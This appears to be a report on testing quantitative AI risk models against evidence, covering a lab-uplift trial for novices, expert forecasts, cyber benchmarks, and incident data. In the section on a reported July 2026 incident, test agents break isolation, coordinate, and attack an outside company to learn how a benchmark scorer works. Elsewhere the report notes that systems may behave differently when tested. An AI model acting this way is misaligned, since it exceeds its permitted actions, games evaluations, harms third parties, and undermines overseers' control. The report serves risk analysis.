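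Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They did find signs of a benefit in the earlier stages. In the cell task, 69 percent of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

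Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

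### What the interval allows

Suppose a risk model gives a novice without AI a 5 percent chance of completing one laboratory task. Applying the trial's estimate raises that chance to 7.1 percent with AI, with an interval of 3.7 to 13.1 percent. If nothing else in the model changes, the estimated risk changes in the same proportion. The data are therefore consistent with language models slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. But the data make a tenfold uplift on a typical task very unlikely, and an expert who had assumed one should revise the estimate.

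An analyst can't estimate the uplift for a sequence of tasks by multiplying together 1.42 for each task. For three tasks, this would give an uplift of 2.9. Hong and colleagues' own model gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so 2.9 is above the top of that range.

The trial also covers only one link. The researchers simplified some of the tasks, and participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all three, and would also need a dangerous pathogen and a way to spread it. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, or already have some training. The trial therefore can't show how likely an epidemic is, even for the models it used.

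The trial shows even less about the models of 2026, because OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end. Participants may have failed because the models were inadequate or because laboratory work takes practice that no text can replace. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they lacked practical skill. But the models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task.

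Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave bad advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was an important cause of failure, the trial's estimate is out of date. However, more accurate advice may not make novices more successful in the lab, and measuring how much it helps would take another trial.

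### From a test result to a revised risk

In a conditional forecast, people state in advance how a test result would change their risk estimate. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. They also asked what that chance would be given different results from a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the group with language models succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did.

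Suppose an analyst gives these three results chances of 80, 15 and 5 percent. The risk estimate before the trial is the weighted average, about 0.41 percent. If the trial then finds that 25 percent succeed, the estimate becomes 0.7 percent. Writing the figures down beforehand makes it harder for the analyst to explain away an unwelcome result.

After the real trial, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This seems a reasonable response to weak results on one link, especially since AI models will have improved by 2028. The change was also small compared with the original disagreement, as the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a two-hundredfold range.

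Conditional forecasts work less well when the condition is far from the harm. In an earlier study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected a model to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

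Taken literally, the experts' answers mean that the risk estimate should have risen fivefold as soon as o3's score was known. But o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where language models helped much less than expected. In giving 1.5 percent, the experts evidently assumed that an AI model this good on a written test would greatly help people in a laboratory. The trial tested that assumption for novices and found little support for it. Parry and colleagues' forecasters, a different panel answering a slightly different question, gave their median of 0.3 percent after o3's result, so they don't seem to have applied the fivefold increase.

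Another of the experts' answers suggests that they didn't distinguish finely between conditions. They put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This is lower than their figure for AI success on the written test, even though the ability to make a virus is much closer to an epidemic than a test score is. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since an AI model that matches virologists might also help trained people. The median expert thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would bring the 1.25 percent back down to 0.4 percent.

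An analyst can also use an explicit model to calculate how a test result translates into harm. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a case in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. The abstract on GovAI's website gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, but the increase is six- or sevenfold in both versions.

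Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the models of mid-2025 did not meet GovAI's condition. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference between their two groups runs from about 10 percentage points lower with language models to 7 points higher. An increase of 10 points falls outside this interval, even though the trial's separate tasks were easier than making influenza. Repeating the trial with newer models could show whether they meet the condition.

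### Benchmarks, simulated networks and incidents

Cyber risk offers more kinds of evidence, and each tests a different part of a risk model:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether an AI system can solve a certain kind of task | Real targets, defenders and victims |
| Cyber range | Whether it can link many steps together in a simulated network | How criminals would use it, and how often |
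| Trial with volunteers | Whether people do better with AI than without | Criminals' skills and motives |
| Recorded incident | That a real attack happened, and roughly what it cost | Most failed attacks, and often AI's part in the successful ones |

SaferAI's cyber models estimate the number of attackers, how many attacks they attempt, the success rate and the damage. Benchmarks, cyber ranges and trials mainly inform the success rate. For the other three factors, an analyst has to rely on incidents or expert judgment, so even a perfect test of an AI system's hacking ability would leave most of the model unchecked.

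Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop welcomed the move toward cyber ranges, such as those of the UK's AI Security Institute, because they are more open-ended than benchmarks. They also worried that AI systems may detect that they are being tested, and that developers may tune systems to score well. A more realistic simulation makes the test more like a real attack, but the results could still be misleading if the AI system behaves differently when tested.

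With records of past attacks, an analyst can backtest a model by running it for an earlier year and comparing its output with what happened. But sources disagree widely about damage. For example, the estimated yearly loss from the ransomware gangs is $31.7 million. If the police put the actual losses at $20 million and a security company put them at $60 million, the estimate is within a factor of two of both. An estimate of $50 million would do almost as well, since it is within a factor of 2.5 of both. Backtesting against such records can therefore detect an error of a factor of ten, but not one of a factor of two.

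Incident records also rarely contain enough detail to test the effect of AI. Common databases of software flaws don't usually note whether attackers used AI to exploit a flaw, even when other sources confirm it. An analyst can therefore learn that attacks increased but not how much AI contributed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were supposed to be completing a hacking benchmark, and some had tasks that were impossible by mistake. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the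 benchmark's automatic scorer worked, although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

California's SB 53 already covered large-scale harm from AI systems that attack without human oversight or evade control, and Jackson and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI systems evade safeguards or several agents interact. But neither gives a sequence of steps like the one in July, when hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to pass a test. "AI evades control" is too broad a description for anyone to estimate how often it would happen or how much harm it would cause.

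SaferAI's nine cyber models did not cover the incident, because all the attackers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* are people who use AI as a tool. Entering the 700 agents as 700 attackers would mean little, since the number of criminal gangs depends on profits and the risk of arrest, while a developer decides how many agents to launch. The models' benchmarks also measure whether an AI system can carry out an attack, not whether it would start one that nobody asked for.

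A model for this kind of event would need different quantities, such as the number of agents a developer runs, the chance that a group of them starts an attack, the chance that the developer's safeguards stop it, and the damage if they don't. It also couldn't treat the agents as independent. They shared information and assigned each other work, so one agent's decision to attack made it easier for others to join.

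METR's account has limits as a source for such a model. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They lacked a small part of the agents' communications and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI published its own report in August, partly informed by METR's investigation, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent evidence. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

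### What one event reveals about a yearly rate

Although 700 agents took part, an analyst should count the attack as one event, because it had a common origin. Suppose AI agents capable of such an attack had been in use for one year, and that attacks occur at random at a constant average rate of λ a year. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly one attack in that year is λ × e^(−λ), where *e* is about 2.718:

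| Average rate | Chance of exactly one attack in a year |
|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 1% |
| One in 2 years | 30% |
| Two a year | 27% |
| Six a year | 1.5% |

The single event is strong evidence against a model that predicted one attack in 100 years. If someone had thought that model and one predicting an attack every two years were equally likely, they should now give the second a 97 percent chance. But the event barely helps to choose between rates of one attack every two years and two a year, which differ fourfold. The standard 95 percent interval for the rate runs from 0.025 attacks a year (one in 40 years) to 5.6 a year.

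Even this wide interval depends on the analyst's choices. If capable agents had been in use for two years instead of one, both ends would be halved. METR also mentions earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which were outside its investigation. If the analyst counted these as two more events, the interval for one year would be 0.6 to 8.8.

The past rate also applies to the future only if conditions stay the same. Developers may run far more agents next year, or they may fix what went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether such behavior resulted from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. An investigation could take weeks or months, but without one an analyst can't tell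 whether to expect more or fewer such attacks.

None of this gives the rate of catastrophes. If attacks like the one in July happened once a year and one in 1,000 became catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.1 percent each year. The July attack helps to estimate how often such attacks happen, but not what fraction of them become catastrophic.

### Missing reports and a missing baseline

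Analysts know about the July attack in such detail partly because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Workshop participants warned that developers tend to publicize successes rather than failures. METR worried that a critical report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

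Trends in reported incidents can be misleading when the reporting rate changes. Suppose there are 20 incidents in one year and companies report a tenth of them. The next year there are 12, but a new law leads companies to report half. Reports triple from two to six while incidents fall by 40 percent. An analyst who used the reports to update a risk model would raise the risk estimate when it should fall. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports through a third party because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. A similar body for AI could make the record more complete, though analysts would still have to allow for the jump in reports when it opened.

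Measuring uplift also requires a baseline without AI, and that baseline is disappearing as AI use spreads. Comparing criminals who use AI with those who don't is a poor substitute, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose AI raises skilled gangs' success rate from 8 to 12 percent and unskilled gangs' from 2 to 3 percent, an uplift of 1.5 times for both. If only the skilled gangs adopt it, an investigator will see 12 percent with AI and 2 percent without, and may conclude that AI makes attacks six times as successful.

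Jackson and colleagues expect that analysts may eventually be able to measure uplift only in studies with recruited participants, as in the biology trial. Even in such studies, it is hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in the Internet-only group still reported occasional use of AI tools, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Future participants may also have learned biology with the help of AI, so a trial could measure only what AI adds during the study.

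### A register of assumptions

An analyst who can't validate a whole model can still keep track of what it assumes. Workshop participants recommended recording the assumptions behind each quantity, with the evidence for them and the analyst's confidence in them. A register for the models discussed here could include the following entries:

| Assumption | Evidence | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|
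| Language models raise a novice's success at a laboratory task about 1.4 times | Trial with mid-2025 models; low confidence | New models give much better laboratory advice, or someone repeats the trial |
| Only people start cyber attacks | Incidents before July 2026 | One confirmed attack by agents that nobody told to attack |
| Five percent of attacks succeed without AI | Incident reports from before AI use was common | Most attackers in new reports use AI |
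| Benchmark scores can show which AI system is more capable | The best systems are well below the maximum | A system solves nearly every task |

The first two triggers have already occurred. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models gave better advice, and the attack on Hugging Face contradicts the second assumption.

The participants generally agreed that analysts should update their models when the evidence changes, and that a fixed schedule isn't enough. If analysts revised their models only each January, a model that assumed all attackers were human would have stayed in use for almost six months after the July attack. In a year with little new evidence, the same schedule would make them redo work unnecessarily. But updating when the evidence changes works only if someone is watching for those changes. Some of the most useful information, such as logs of how criminals use an AI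 model, belongs to the developers, so outside analysts may not learn that an assumption has failed.

The register should also specify what to revise. If a repeat of the biology trial found a threefold uplift, the analysts could replace the 1.4 and recompute the risk. But to account for the July attack, they would have to write a new scenario and build a separate model from it.
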